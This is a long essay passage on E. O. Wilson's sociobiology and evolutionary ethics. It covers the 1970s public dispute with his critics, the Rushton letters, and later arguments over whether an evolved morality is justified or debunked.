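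The argument is also hard to reconcile with *Sociobiology*, where Wilson had concluded that no single set of moral standards could apply to all human populations, or even to people of different ages and sexes. The Harvard physiologist Bernard Davis thought Wilson focused too much on what members of a species share, and doubted that biology would give ethics a firm foundation when people differ genetically. A defender of universal rights can answer Davis more easily than Wilson can, because people can have equal rights without having the same genes or wanting the same things.

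### Four ways to biologicize ethics

In an essay of the early 1990s, Kitcher argued that "biologicizing" ethics could mean four different things, and that Wilson moved between them without warning:

1. Biologists could explain how people came to have moral concepts and make moral judgments.
2. They could supply facts which, together with moral principles we already accept, lead to new practical conclusions.
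3. They could settle what moral statements are about, and whether any are objectively true.
4. They could discover new basic moral principles.

Incest avoidance was one of Wilson's favourite examples. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful recessive gene, so selection should favour people who do not want to mate with their siblings. Joseph Shepher studied Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. Among 2,769 marriages, he found none between people who had been in the same group since birth. Wilson considered this sort of aversion an innate learning rule that particular societies reinforce with incest taboos.

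This is reasonable evidence for an explanation of the first kind, though only of part of the taboo. Gordon pointed out that the Church of England long forbade a man to marry his dead wife's sister, who need not be related to him, and that Egyptian royal families prescribed marriage between brother and sister. A rule about childhood companions explains neither practice. The example therefore supports the claim that selection shaped some moral feelings much more than it supports Wilson's hope of explaining why people make particular moral choices at particular times.

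Wilson also calls incest "evil", because it causes abnormalities in children. This is an argument of the second kind, since it combines a fact about genes with the principle that we should not cause children serious harm, which nearly everyone accepted before there was any genetics. The moral conclusion depends on that principle, not on people's aversion to incest. Two unrelated people from the same kibbutz group would wrong nobody by marrying, even if all their neighbours were repelled.

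Wilson's defence of homosexuality works less well. He suggested that a tendency to it might have spread by kin selection, if people without children helped to raise their relatives' children, and he concluded that nobody could justify persecuting homosexuals for violating natural law. This answers anyone who thinks homosexuality is wrong because it is unnatural. But the evidence for the kin-selection explanation has always been weak, and a person's right to be left alone should not depend on whether homosexuality evolved that way.

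Claims of the third kind need more support than an evolutionary history. Wilson held that moral rules belong to a species and have no source outside it, a position he later developed with the philosopher Michael Ruse. But people's ability to count also evolved, and this does not show that arithmetic is only a fact about human brains. Whether morality resembles arithmetic in this respect is a philosophical question, and *Sociobiology* contains little argument about it.

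If Wilson meant his three values as basic principles, they are claims of the fourth kind. He offered facts about sexual reproduction, rare combinations of genes and mammalian societies, but each fact supports a value only when combined with a value he already held. Kitcher accepted that biologists could make progress with the first task and contribute to the second, but thought that Wilson had failed at the fourth. Gordon reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that Hume and Moore were wrong and that Wilson had derived a moral code rigorously from genetics. He then imagined a theologian with a code based on the Sermon on the Mount and a follower of Bentham with one based on pleasure. Biology cannot determine which of the three codes is best, because that depends on what a moral code ought to do.

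### Hampshire on two kinds of interest

The Oxford philosopher Stuart Hampshire reviewed *On Human Nature* in "The Illusion of Sociobiology", published in The New York Review of Books on 12 October 1978. A group of Wilson's political opponents wrote to say that they were pleased with the review but wished it had gone beyond philosophy. Hampshire's main objection, as Wilson quotes it, was that sociobiologists try to join explanations that serve different purposes and "cannot be welded into a continuous whole". He meant that people have two sets of interests in human conduct, neither of which can replace the other, not that brains and minds belong to separate worlds.

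Knowing how someone came to believe a theorem is no substitute for a proof. Singer similarly argued that however many facts people have about why they make the moral choices they do, they still have to choose for themselves.

Wilson replied to Hampshire in Michigan that the interests of the mind are products of evolution and depend on the nervous system and the species, so science can explain them. He added that, to his knowledge, nobody had rebutted this. Hampshire did not need to rebut it, because mathematicians' interest in theorems also has a biological explanation, and they could learn all of that explanation without proving a theorem.

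### Hamilton's rule as a moral rule

The simplest way to draw ethics from genes would be to obey Hamilton's rule. A woman ought then to help her full brother but not her cousin if the cost to her is 1 and the benefit to the relative is 3. She ought never to bear any cost for strangers who cannot repay her, however many there are or however much they would benefit, because the rule multiplies the benefit by relatedness, which for strangers is 0. Trivers's theory would add neighbours who might help her later, but it would still leave out people starving on another continent and anyone who is dying.

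Wilson thought this describes most people fairly well. He said that they value remote contemporaries "at next to nothing", and that this attitude is the one most likely to maximise inclusive fitness, which counts a person's effects on relatives' reproduction as well as on their own. But he did not recommend the attitude. In the same lecture he listed ethnocentricity, xenophobia, territoriality and unrestrained reproduction among the inherited tendencies that have become dangerous. His third value is rights for everyone, including strangers.

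Wilson therefore had some standard for judging an evolved feeling bad. Sometimes he wrote as if that standard were fitness under present conditions. He said that what was adaptive in the Pleistocene, when people lived by hunting and gathering, "can be maladaptive today". Hatred of foreigners may well be maladaptive between countries with nuclear weapons. But the people of a strong country might increase their fitness by exterminating a weak one and settling the land, and by this standard that would be good. A healthy young man would also have to spend as much time as he could donating to sperm banks.

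Elsewhere in the lecture Wilson appeals to health, security, freedom and pleasure. He says people want these for themselves and, if it takes little sacrifice, for their distant descendants. By this standard xenophobia is wrong because it gets people hurt and killed. Sidgwick could have accepted most of this standard without any knowledge of genetics. But it also needs the premise that a stranger's health and freedom matter, which can't be derived from Hamilton's rule.

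Wilson saw part of the difficulty. He granted that people "might conceivably agree" to judge conduct by something unconnected with fitness, but he doubted they ever would, because he thought a life spent defying the brain's innate promptings would end in misery and social instability. He also wrote that we must choose among these promptings using guides that are themselves promptings of the same kind. He compared them to a musical instrument on which we should stress some notes and soften others. But selection produced xenophobia as well as sympathy, just as it produced both T. H. Huxley's thief and his philanthropist, so the fact that sympathy evolved cannot be the reason to favor it.

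Singer proposed that we choose by reasoning. If a man takes the largest share of the food and says only that he wants it, he gives the others no reason to agree. If he says that he is the hungriest, they may agree, but that reason applies equally to anyone as hungry as he is, including a member of the next tribe. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because people who step on for a short distance may be carried further than they meant to go. He thought this was how concern had spread beyond family and tribe, and that consistency would eventually extend it to animals.

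This argument explains better than Wilson does why sympathy should overrule xenophobia, because impartial reasoning takes a stranger's pain into account and a dislike of strangers does not. Its weakness is that it applies only to people who want to justify themselves. Someone strong enough to take the food without anyone's agreement can decline to reason this way, and he contradicts himself only if he claims that the others ought to approve.

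## The public dispute over sociobiology, 1975 to 1979

C. H. Waddington, who had once looked for a moral standard in the direction of evolution, reviewed Wilson's *Sociobiology* for The New York Review of Books in August 1975. *Beyond Controversy?* (Stuhrmann, 2026) reports that Waddington admired the book as a survey of animal societies but thought it strange that 700 pages on social behaviour never mentioned the mind. In November the magazine printed a letter that objected to such praise and attacked the book's politics. Waddington had died in September, but Wilson replied, and the argument continued for the rest of the decade.

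### The letter of 13 November 1975

*Against "Sociobiology"* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975) called Wilson the latest in a "long parade of biological determinists". Its sixteen signatories worked in the Boston area and included a pre-medical student, a schoolteacher and a psychiatrist. Two others, Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin, were members of Wilson's department at Harvard.

"Against 'Sociobiology'", a letter published in 1975, traced biological determinism from Spencer through American eugenicists to Konrad Lorenz and Robert Ardrey, who had written popular books on aggression and territory in the 1960s. It said that such theories had provided "an important basis" for American sterilisation laws and for the eugenics policies that led to the gas chambers in Nazi Germany. It argued that the theories kept returning, despite scientists' refutations, because they gave privileged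 groups "a genetic justification of the status quo".

The signatories also objected on scientific grounds that Wilson had written about genes for conformity, spite and homosexuality without evidence that any existed. They said that his use of words like "slavery" and "caste" for ants made human slavery look natural. Wilson knew that societies can change within a few generations, too fast for selection, and explained this by a "multiplier effect" that turns small genetic changes into large social ones. The signatories said he gave no good reason to believe in this effect. They accepted that human behaviour has genetic components, but suspected that what all humans share biologically has more to do with eating and sleeping than with warfare or money.

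They also accused Wilson of reasoning that whatever exists is adaptive, that "what is adaptive is good", and that whatever exists is therefore good. This would be the bridge premise in its crudest form. But in the same paragraph they complained that he had dismissed social unrest as maladaptive and called human responses to outsiders crude and primitive, which is inconsistent with believing that everything that exists is good.

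### Wilson's reply

Wilson (1975) replied a month later in *For Sociobiology*, quoting an article he had published that October. The article warned against the naturalistic fallacy, which he described as concluding that "what is, should be". He wrote that a tendency to make war might be in our genes because it had helped our ancestors, but that acting on it now could destroy everyone. He also wrote that "genetic biases can be trespassed, passions averted or redirected, and ethics altered".

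This clears Wilson of the argument in the letter, but his warning is weaker than Moore's. He warned against following a genetic bias on the grounds that the world had changed and that following it would be "bad biology". Someone could accept this and still think a bias has authority as long as it remains useful.

Wilson also showed that his critics had quoted him carelessly. He had written in *Scientific American* that ant slavery probably held no lesson for human beings. The signatories had quoted the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's view that culture has largely taken over from genes, followed by Wilson's remark that "the very opposite could be true", as if Wilson were rejecting Dobzhansky's view. In the book, the remark came fourteen lines later and concerned the narrower question of whether a trait missing from a few societies must be learned.

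### The exchange in *BioScience*

By March 1976 the critics had grown to 35 and called themselves the Sociobiology Study Group of Science for the People, an organisation of radical scientists that came out of the protests against the Vietnam War. *BioScience* printed their critique, *Sociobiology: Another Biological Determinism* (1976), alongside Wilson's reply. They now objected that such theories made existing institutions look legitimate, whatever the motives of individual scientists.

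Wilson (1976), in *Academic Vigilantism and the Political Significance of Sociobiology*, accused the group of judging science by whether it suited their politics. The group's own papers offer some support for this, though people with political motives can still be right about the evidence. Jumonville (2002), in *The Cultural Politics of the Sociobiology Debate*, found that in 1977 the group's members described their chief function, apart from educating themselves, as producing "ideological weapons" against sociobiology.

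Jon Beckwith, a microbiologist at Harvard Medical School, attended 53 of the meetings recorded in the minutes that Jumonville studied, which run from June 1976 to March 1980. Lewontin attended 11 and Gould 6. Newspapers, however, presented the dispute as a quarrel among famous Harvard professors.

### Water in Washington

In February 1978 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a symposium on sociobiology in Washington. According to *AAAS: Sociobiology on the Run* (Beckwith and Lange, 1978), as Wilson was about to speak, ten to fifteen members of another group, the Committee Against Racism, marched onto the stage, chanted that they charged him with genocide, and poured water over his head. Wilson had a broken leg at the time. Much of the audience gave him a standing ovation, and he went on with his talk.

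After the attack on Wilson, one of the two authors stood up to dissociate Science for the People from it. Both were also annoyed that it had won Wilson sympathy and made his talk harder to criticise. Sastre writes in *Sociobiology on Trial* that Gould condemned the attack too.

In the Quillette interview *Speaking with E. O. Wilson* (2021), Wilson blamed the hostility of that year on Gould, Lewontin and a few other Harvard colleagues, and said that racism had never entered his thinking. He had some reason to connect his colleagues with the protesters, because in 1975 a Harvard student committee had cited the Science for the People letter in leaflets that called his book "dangerously racist". But one of the professors in the Science for the People group had told the student newspaper that sociobiology was not a racist doctrine, though he thought it could encourage racist ones.

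### Whether the adaptive stories were tested

One of the critics' three main charges was that sociobiologists made up untested stories about how a behaviour had helped people survive. Gould and Lewontin gave the fullest version of this charge in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979).

Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits of living things may be by-products, like the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left between neighbouring arches when builders put a dome on four round arches. In St Mark's, each holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water. The spaces are by-products of the arches, though the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin compared biologists who find a purpose in every trait to Dr Pangloss, to whom Julian Huxley had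 once compared Waddington.

One of their examples was an experiment on mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and behaved aggressively towards their mates. In the later trials, they were much less aggressive towards both. Barash reasoned that a rival is the greatest threat before the eggs are laid, when he could still father the young.

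Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing other males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. When another team ran a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that these males could not easily find new mates and so had to treat the ones they had well. They concluded that both results agreed with evolutionary theory.

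Wilson had given his best answer in 1976, when he said that he and Trivers had proposed competing hypotheses, including that a behaviour was not an adaptation at all. He also said that he meant his chapter on humans as a beginning. Kin selection and reciprocal altruism do make different predictions about whom people will help.

Biologists had already tested some of these ideas on animals. Sherman would have been wrong about ground squirrels if the females had called no more often than the males. Some ideas about humans were testable too. In 1978 Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith predicted that people would defend land only where food was plentiful and predictable enough to make it worth defending. The prediction fitted the Paiute of the Owens Valley in California, who defended their land, and the Western Shoshone, who lived on scarcer and less reliable food and mostly did not.

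The charge is therefore unfair to sociobiology as a whole but fair to much of what Wilson wrote about humans. For instance, he adopted the suggestion that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat. Gould and Lewontin replied that only privileged people ate the victims, that they ate only the limbs, and that many experts doubted there had been a shortage. Stuhrmann found that even reviewers who admired *Sociobiology* thought its chapter on humans was the weakest.

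### Whether the theory implied fixed behaviour

The second charge was that Wilson thought genes determine how people behave. His best answer was that he had said the opposite. In *BioScience* he placed human social behaviour "closer to the environmentalist than to the genetic pole". In *On Human Nature*, as Jumonville reports, he wrote that learning accounts for almost all the differences between human societies.

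Wilson also explained that he used the term genetic control to mean that no upbringing could make human beings live like ring-tailed lemurs or hamadryas baboons, and that large numbers of genes must be responsible. He did not mean that there was one gene for spite and another for homosexuality. This is convincing, but we can infer little from it about which human societies are possible, because a peaceful village and an empire at war are both very unlike a troop of lemurs.

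The critics argued that Islamic civilisation had risen and declined in fewer than thirty generations, much too quickly for selection to be the cause. Wilson agreed, and had used similar examples himself, such as the changes in Japan after the Second World War. The critics denied that they believed upbringing determines everything. But they claimed to know of "no relevant constraints" that biology places on society, which is hard to believe because human babies need years of care.

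The charge is stronger against some of the claims in *On Human Nature*. In May 1979 The New York Review of Books printed a letter in which thirteen critics quoted Wilson's forecast that men would probably still be over-represented in politics, business and science even if women had equal education and equal access to every profession. He had also declared Sumner's ideal society and that of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin "biologically impossible". The critics objected that he had no evidence for these claims. In the mid-1970s women earned roughly a fifth of American doctorates in biology, and they now earn more than half. Men still hold most seats in Congress, but nobody could have told from the 1978 proportions where the biological limits lay, if there were any.

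Some inherited traits can be changed, though both sides sometimes wrote as if none could. Phenylketonuria, for example, is inherited and causes severe intellectual disability if untreated, but a special diet started soon after birth prevents most of the damage.

### Whether it served to justify inequality

The third charge could mean that Wilson intended to defend inequality or that other people used his work to do so. There is little evidence that he intended it. He was a liberal who admired Franklin Roosevelt, and he opposed the persecution of homosexuals. According to Segerstråle (2000), in *Politics by Scientific Means and Science by Political Means*, Wilson said he had added the chapter on humans to provoke social scientists into taking biology seriously. Some colleagues, including the biologist John Maynard Smith, found it hard to believe that he could have been so unaware of the politics.

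The comparison with Nazi eugenics was unfair. Writers had used other theories about heredity to defend terrible policies, but this does not show that Wilson's theory was false or that his book supported such policies.

The critics had better evidence that other people were using sociobiology politically. In April 1978 *Business Week* published "A Genetic Defense of the Free Market", which reported that government programmes were "preordained to fail" if they forced people to be less selfish than their genes made them. The 1979 letter also complained that *Time* and *Newsweek* had described male dominance as inevitable. These articles show that journalists used the theory to defend existing arrangements, but they do not show that any government or employer acted differently as a result.

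Critics of sociobiology showed a sensational film, *Sociobiology: Doing What Comes Naturally* (1976), around Boston to discredit sociobiologists, who they assumed had made or approved it. The film ended with the sound of machine guns and military boots. Stuhrmann (2023), in *Sociobiology on Screen*, found that it was an ordinary Canadian television documentary and that the sociobiologists hated it too.

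Wilson's best answer was that scientific theories and political views are only loosely connected. The psychologist B. F. Skinner believed that the environment shapes nearly all behaviour, and the radical left detested his politics. Noam Chomsky, a linguist on the left, believed in an innate human nature and argued that if people were completely malleable, those in power would have no reason not to mould them.

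Chomsky's examples show that a belief in human nature doesn't have to make anyone conservative. But a ruler who can mould his subjects may still be wrong to do it, so the case for their freedom doesn't have to depend on biology. Wilson's answer also doesn't excuse his forecast about women, in which he made a claim about what would be lost in achieving equality with very little evidence for it.

### Wilson's letters about J. Philippe Rushton

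Wilson died in late December 2021. Just over a month later, *The Last Refuge of Scoundrels* (Farina and Gibbons, 2022) included extracts from letters in his papers at the Library of Congress. The letters showed that he had repeatedly supported J. Philippe Rushton, a Canadian psychologist who claimed that races differ genetically in intelligence and sexual behaviour.

In the 1960s Wilson and the ecologist Robert MacArthur helped develop a theory that contrasts species that have many young and give them little care with species that have few and give them a lot of care. Rushton applied this theory to human races, and argued that Black people had evolved to have more children and to be less intelligent. In 1987 Wilson declined to sponsor Rushton's paper for a leading journal, saying it would be "counterproductive for both of us". He did referee it for another journal and called it brilliant,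 but that journal rejected it after a different referee explained that Rushton had misused the theory. In 1990 Wilson wrote to Rushton's university to defend him against an unfavourable review of his work.

Two historians independently read the same correspondence as Farina and Gibbons and came to similar conclusions in *Ideology as Biology*, published in The New York Review of Books. Their agreement matters because readers might suspect Farina and Gibbons, who were writing in the magazine of Science for the People, of selecting the worst passages. The historians did not call Wilson a white nationalist or dismiss his other work. They thought he had felt unfairly attacked and had been drawn to people who told him he was right.

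In January 2022, before Farina and Gibbons published the extracts, 35 of Wilson's defenders signed an open letter answering an essay in *Scientific American* that had criticised his legacy. The letter quoted his 1981 statement that the scientific study of social behaviour gives no justification for racism. Sastre, writing later, compares the campaign against Wilson to a witch hunt but does not mention Rushton.

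The letters date from a decade or more after *Sociobiology*, so they cannot show that the book was racist, but they make it harder to accept Wilson's view that only his critics let politics affect their judgment of science. In them he praised an argument that misapplied a theory he had worked on himself, partly because he thought its author was brave to break a taboo.

### Later judgements of the dispute

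Segerstråle, who interviewed many of the participants, thinks both sides were trying to defend good science but disagreed about what it was. Wilson was willing to build models around genes that nobody had found, and expected later research to fill in the details. Lewontin wanted the genes identified before anyone built models around them. He also feared that any study of the genetics of human behaviour would produce a pseudoscience that powerful people would misuse.

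She also suggests that the political quarrel helped Gould and Lewontin get a hearing for their scientific criticism of adaptive stories. Gould said in 1984 that they had taken a strong position "in order to open up the debate to scientific criticism". This may explain part of what they did, but Gould was recalling events years later, and most members of the study group did not work on evolution and had no theory of it to promote.

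Kin selection became a standard part of animal biology. In 1989 the Animal Behavior Society rated *Sociobiology* the most important book ever written on animal behavior, ahead of one by Darwin. Wilson later turned against kin selection, criticising it in *Nature* in 2010 with two mathematical biologists. More than 130 scientists signed a reply.

Sociobiology's claims about humans are still disputed. Most researchers who study human behaviour from an evolutionary point of view call themselves evolutionary psychologists, behavioural ecologists or students of cultural evolution. Stuhrmann notes that they rarely call their own work "sociobiology". Dennis, in *The strange survival and apparent resurgence of sociobiology*, describes sociobiology as very marginal in the social sciences.

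Geneticists can now look for the genes that the critics said nobody had found. In 2019 a study of nearly half a million people found that many genetic variants, each with a very small effect, are associated with same-sex sexual behaviour. This agrees with Wilson's remark about large numbers of genes, but it is not evidence that they spread by kin selection, as he suggested.

Writers around the book's fiftieth anniversary disagreed about how far events had vindicated Wilson. Sastre thinks the data have confirmed his intuitions. Sear (2025), in *The Legacy of Wilson's Sociobiology for the Human Evolutionary Behavioral Sciences*, observes that Wilson's "bombastic style and speculations" about humans attracted both attention and criticism. Sastre's view is reasonable for the general idea that evolution influences human behaviour, which the 1975 signatories had partly conceded, but it is too generous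 to many of Wilson's particular claims.

### Explaining a behaviour and accepting it

A biologist can explain aggression without approving of it, just as a historian can explain why a war broke out. The signatories of 1975 ignored this distinction when they took Wilson's explanations for endorsements. Wilson insisted on it but did not always keep to it. In his *BioScience* article, he argued that biology should make people cautious about "radical social change", shortly before he accused his critics of drawing political conclusions too directly from scientific theories.

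He used the distinction again to defend Rushton, telling the university that describing racial differences scientifically is not racism, which he defined as using the description "to advocate discrimination". But a false description of a group can harm its members even if its author recommends nothing.

The critics were right that calling a behaviour natural can change what people accept, whether or not it logically should. This can also help people whom society has treated badly. In 2008 the political scientists Donald Haider-Markel and Mark Joslyn reported that Americans who thought homosexuality was inborn were more likely to support gay rights. This is a correlation, and some people may have adopted the belief because they already supported those rights. But Wilson evidently expected such beliefs to matter, since he used a biological explanation to argue for tolerance.

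A manager who reads that men naturally dominate business may stop wondering why he has promoted so few women, without ever concluding that men ought to dominate. Pointing out the naturalistic fallacy would not help, because he has not committed it. He has accepted a claim about causes, and the way to answer him is to show how weak the evidence for it is.

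## Later answers: does an evolved origin justify morality, undermine it or neither?

In 1986 the American historian of science Robert J. Richards argued that the naturalistic fallacy is not a fallacy. Most of Wilson's critics had assumed that facts about evolution cannot justify a moral claim by themselves, but Richards thought the right facts could. Other writers of the period concluded that an evolved morality has no justification at all.

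### Richards on the drowning child

Richards defended his argument against five critics later that year in *Justification Through Biological Faith*. He asks readers to assume, without proof, that kin selection and selection between groups made people care about their community, help those in distress at some sacrifice to themselves, and approve of others who do the same. He claims only that if this account is true, moral conclusions follow from it.

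Suppose a woman sees a child drowning and concludes that she ought to try to save him. Hume would say she has left out a premise. Richards replies that she is using a rule of inference that takes her from "this act would help the community" to "I ought to do it". He thinks evolution gave people this rule along with the basic rules of logic, and that nobody commits a fallacy by following a rule of logic without stating it as a premise. To anyone who disputes the rule, he argues that evolution has made human beings fundamentally altruistic and that things ought to act according to what they fundamentally are, so human beings ought to act altruistically.

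One objection is that this "ought" only predicts behaviour. Someone who sees lightning may say that thunder ought to follow, meaning that she expects it. If selection has made people helpful, a bystander ought to jump into the water in the same sense, but saying this does not mean that he has done wrong if he stays on the bank. Richards answers that the moral "ought" works like the scientific one but has a different subject. In the moral case, he argues, the biologist is describing a disposition to act for the good of the community, and acting from that motive is what people mean by acting morally.

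The bystander can accept all of this, agree that people call jumping in "moral", and still ask why he should do it. Richards also has trouble explaining why people are fundamentally altruistic. The philosopher Alan Gewirth pointed out that selection gave people murderous impulses too. Richards agreed, but replied that these impulses have different causes from altruism. That is true, but if aggression turned out to be more basic than altruism, his rule would require people to be aggressive. He seems to pick altruism because he already thinks it is better.

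Richards's comparison with logic has a similar weakness. He cites an experiment in which almost 60 per cent of scientists with no training in logic failed to recognise the valid rule that if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. Richards takes this to show that people can miss a principle that evolution has prepared them to follow. But we say that the majority got it wrong, which suggests that people's disposition to accept a rule of logic is not what makes it valid.

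On this theory, what people ought to do depends heavily on what they believe. Richards says an Inca priest who sacrificed a virgin every year for his people's sake could be acting morally, because he meant to help them. Better knowledge would show that the killing was useless, but if it had worked, the theory would have given the priest little reason to spare her.

In *Natural Ethical Facts* (2003), the American philosopher William Casebeer appealed to functions instead. A heart that cannot pump is a bad heart, because selection preserved hearts for pumping. Casebeer thought people have functions too, and ought to live in the way that lets them function well. This gives a biological standard of success and failure, but not yet a moral one. A newly hatched cuckoo has a hollow in its back that helps it tip a reed warbler's eggs out of the nest. A chick that can't do this is defective as a cuckoo,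 but anyone who cared about the warbler's eggs would have no reason to regret the defect.

### Ruse and Wilson's useful illusion

Richards saw his theory as a rival to that of Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse, who co-wrote a 1985 article in *New Scientist* and a longer paper in 1986. Ruse's *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (2009) begins with their best-known claim, that ethics is an illusion natural selection produced "to make us good cooperators".

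They meant that the illusion is the belief that kindness is a duty whatever anybody feels about it, not that people only pretend to be kind. Ruse thinks morality is an adaptation, like hands and teeth, and that looking for its justification is a mistake. But he thinks people who saw it that way would stop being moral, so selection also made morality seem objective. He rejects the older evolutionary ethics because it relied on evolution being progressive, which he thinks is far from obvious.

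Elsewhere Ruse compares moral belief to the spiritualism that spread during the First World War, when bereaved parents heard messages from their dead sons at séances. He argues that once we understand how grief and suggestion produced these experiences, we stop looking for a justification for the parents' belief. The comparison is of limited help because we already had good reasons to think that the dead do not send messages. Selection also explains why people can see an approaching train, but that gives us no reason to think the train is an illusion.

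Ruse answers that any animal on the track needs to detect the train, whereas quite different moral feelings could have made people cooperate. His example is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, who thought it his duty to hate the Russians and knew that they hated him. The two sides still restrained each other, and a species could have evolved to cooperate on those terms. This is a reasonable guess about evolution, but it leaves open whether such a species would be making a moral mistake.

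### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce, another philosopher, drew a more cautious conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. A woman discovers that somebody once slipped her this pill and that she has no other grounds for the belief. Napoleon did lose, but she should now suspend judgment until she has looked it up. Joyce thinks people who learn how their moral beliefs evolved are in her position. This is an evolutionary debunking argument, an argument that moral beliefs lose their justification because selection shaped them without tracking moral truth.

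Joyce doesn't think an evolved origin undermines every belief. Suppose three lions are chasing a man and two give up. If he can subtract, he knows he is still in danger, and this helps him because there really is one lion left. We can't explain why the ability to subtract was useful without assuming that the arithmetic is true. By contrast, the belief that cheating is wrong could have helped people cooperate whether or not cheating is wrong. Joyce concludes that we don't need moral truths to explain moral beliefs, and that we should be agnostic about moral truths unless we find other evidence.

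### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's target is moral realism, along with similar views about other kinds of value. A realist holds that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. The realist must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has one.
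3. If it has none, most of our value judgments are probably mistaken.
4. If it has one, selection must have favoured our ancestors for grasping those truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realism cannot account for the influence of selection on our values.

For the first step, she asks why people everywhere tend to think that they should protect their own children and repay those who help them. Her answer is that creatures that took kindness as a reason to harm someone in return, or thought strangers' children mattered more than their own, would have left few descendants. She thinks people inherit simple tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young, which shape the moral judgments they later make, and she doubts that they inherit whole judgments. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, they would probably think differently about males that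 kill other males' offspring.

Street illustrates step 3 with a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer. He would reach Bermuda only by luck. The obvious objection is that he has a compass, since people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street accepts that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she argues that we can only test a value judgment against other value judgments, and if selection distorted nearly all of them, it distorted the ones we use for testing too.

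In step 4 she compares two explanations of why parents think they should care for their children. The first is that it is true and that recognising such truths helped our ancestors. The second is that parents who thought so looked after their children, so more of those children survived. The second explanation is simpler, because it does not need independent moral truths. It is also clearer, because it is hard to see how noticing an independent moral truth would help an animal survive in the way that noticing a predator does. And it explains more, including why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders. Many of us now think this is wrong, so the realist can't say that the tendency spread because it was correct.

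Street thinks we should give up realism and accept that value depends on our attitudes, in which case it's no coincidence that the two agree. This avoids the sceptical conclusion that we know nothing about value, but it may also weaken morality's authority. On one view of this kind, a person has a reason to do something only if she would still think she had one after thinking all her values through. A thief with consistent values who would not care about his victims however long he reflected would then have no reason to stop stealing.

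### One origin, two opposite conclusions

Richards and the debunkers draw opposite conclusions from the fact that selection shaped moral feeling. Most people believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers' children. If survival value justified a belief, the evolutionary history of parental care would support this one. The debunkers say that this history undermines the belief, because people would have come to hold it even if it were false.

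Justifying and debunking arguments rest on opposite views of the bridge premise, that what is right is whatever helped our ancestors to survive. If that premise were true, selection would have been a fairly good guide to what is right, and there would be nothing to debunk. Debunking arguments therefore work only if moral truth is something other than survival value, and someone who accepts that can no longer use survival value alone to justify a moral belief. Wilson came close to holding both positions. In 1978 he drew three values from human biology, and in 1985 he and Ruse called the objectivity of morality an illusion.

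Some realists have tried to answer Street with a version of the bridge premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Enoch's proposal that survival and reproduction may themselves be good, in which case selection gave people many true beliefs by making them value what promotes both. David Copp holds that moral truths are about the rules a society needs to last, cooperate and live in peace with other societies, so selection for cooperation would have led people roughly towards those truths. Street replied that Copp finds his theory plausible because he has an evolved mind. Enoch faces the same problem when he relies on the intuition that survival is good.

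Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid defending a premise of this sort. He considers what follows if a single claim about value, roughly that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, is true and what follows if it is false. If it is true, selection has led us to many true beliefs by making us enjoy what is good for us. If it is false, many of our value judgments are mistaken, and the realist should admit it. He concludes that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. This shows that realism is consistent with evolution, but someone who wants to know whether her own moral beliefs are true still has to find out whether the claim about pleasure and pain is true.

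Other writers use debunking only against their opponents' views. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2014 that selection explains away our belief in special duties to family and friends, while reason supports the utilitarian principle that everyone's good counts equally. The philosopher William FitzPatrick, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry in July 2025, replies that utilitarians' concern for all humanity may likewise be a misfiring of the sympathy that evolved in small groups. If utilitarians can answer that they also have good reasons for their view, so can a mother who thinks she has special duties to her son.

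### Williams and Dawkins on resisting selection

Two biologists who had done much to explain selection at the level of genes thought that people should oppose it. One of them, George C. Williams, argued in a 1988 article in *Zygon* that modern biology supported the view T. H. Huxley took in his Romanes Lecture and justified an even harsher verdict on nature. Williams reversed the naturalistic fallacy, writing that "what is, in the biological world, normally ought not".

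Infanticide was part of Williams's case. When a male Hanuman langur, a South Asian monkey, takes over a troop, he often kills the nursing infants. Their mothers then become fertile again sooner and mate with him. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy described this in the 1970s and argued that selection favoured it, though some of her colleagues thought crowding had made the monkeys behave abnormally. In 1999 Carola Borries and colleagues published DNA tests from a population in Nepal, showing that the males had not been killing their own offspring. Williams also pointed to cannibalism and other killing within species. He thought selection had produced the human capacity for morality by accident, "in its boundless stupidity".

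This evidence is a good answer to anyone who looks to nature for moral guidance. But a langur, like Stephen's wolf, cannot know that it is doing wrong. Williams is judging the results by a standard he already had, presumably that killing infants is cruel. He could not have learned that standard by condemning whatever selection favours, because selection also favours nursing infants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a more modest conclusion from similar cases, such as male lions killing cubs and male superb fairy-wrens seeking matings outside the pair. Even if men had inherited similar tendencies for similar reasons, that would be no argument for living that way.

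Richard Dawkins had called for resistance to our genes in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He told readers to teach generosity because "we are born selfish", and ended the original book by saying that people alone can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". Critics asked how creatures built by genes could rebel against them. Dawkins answered that people rebel every time they use contraception. Selection made sex enjoyable because it led to children, and contraception lets people enjoy sex without conceiving.

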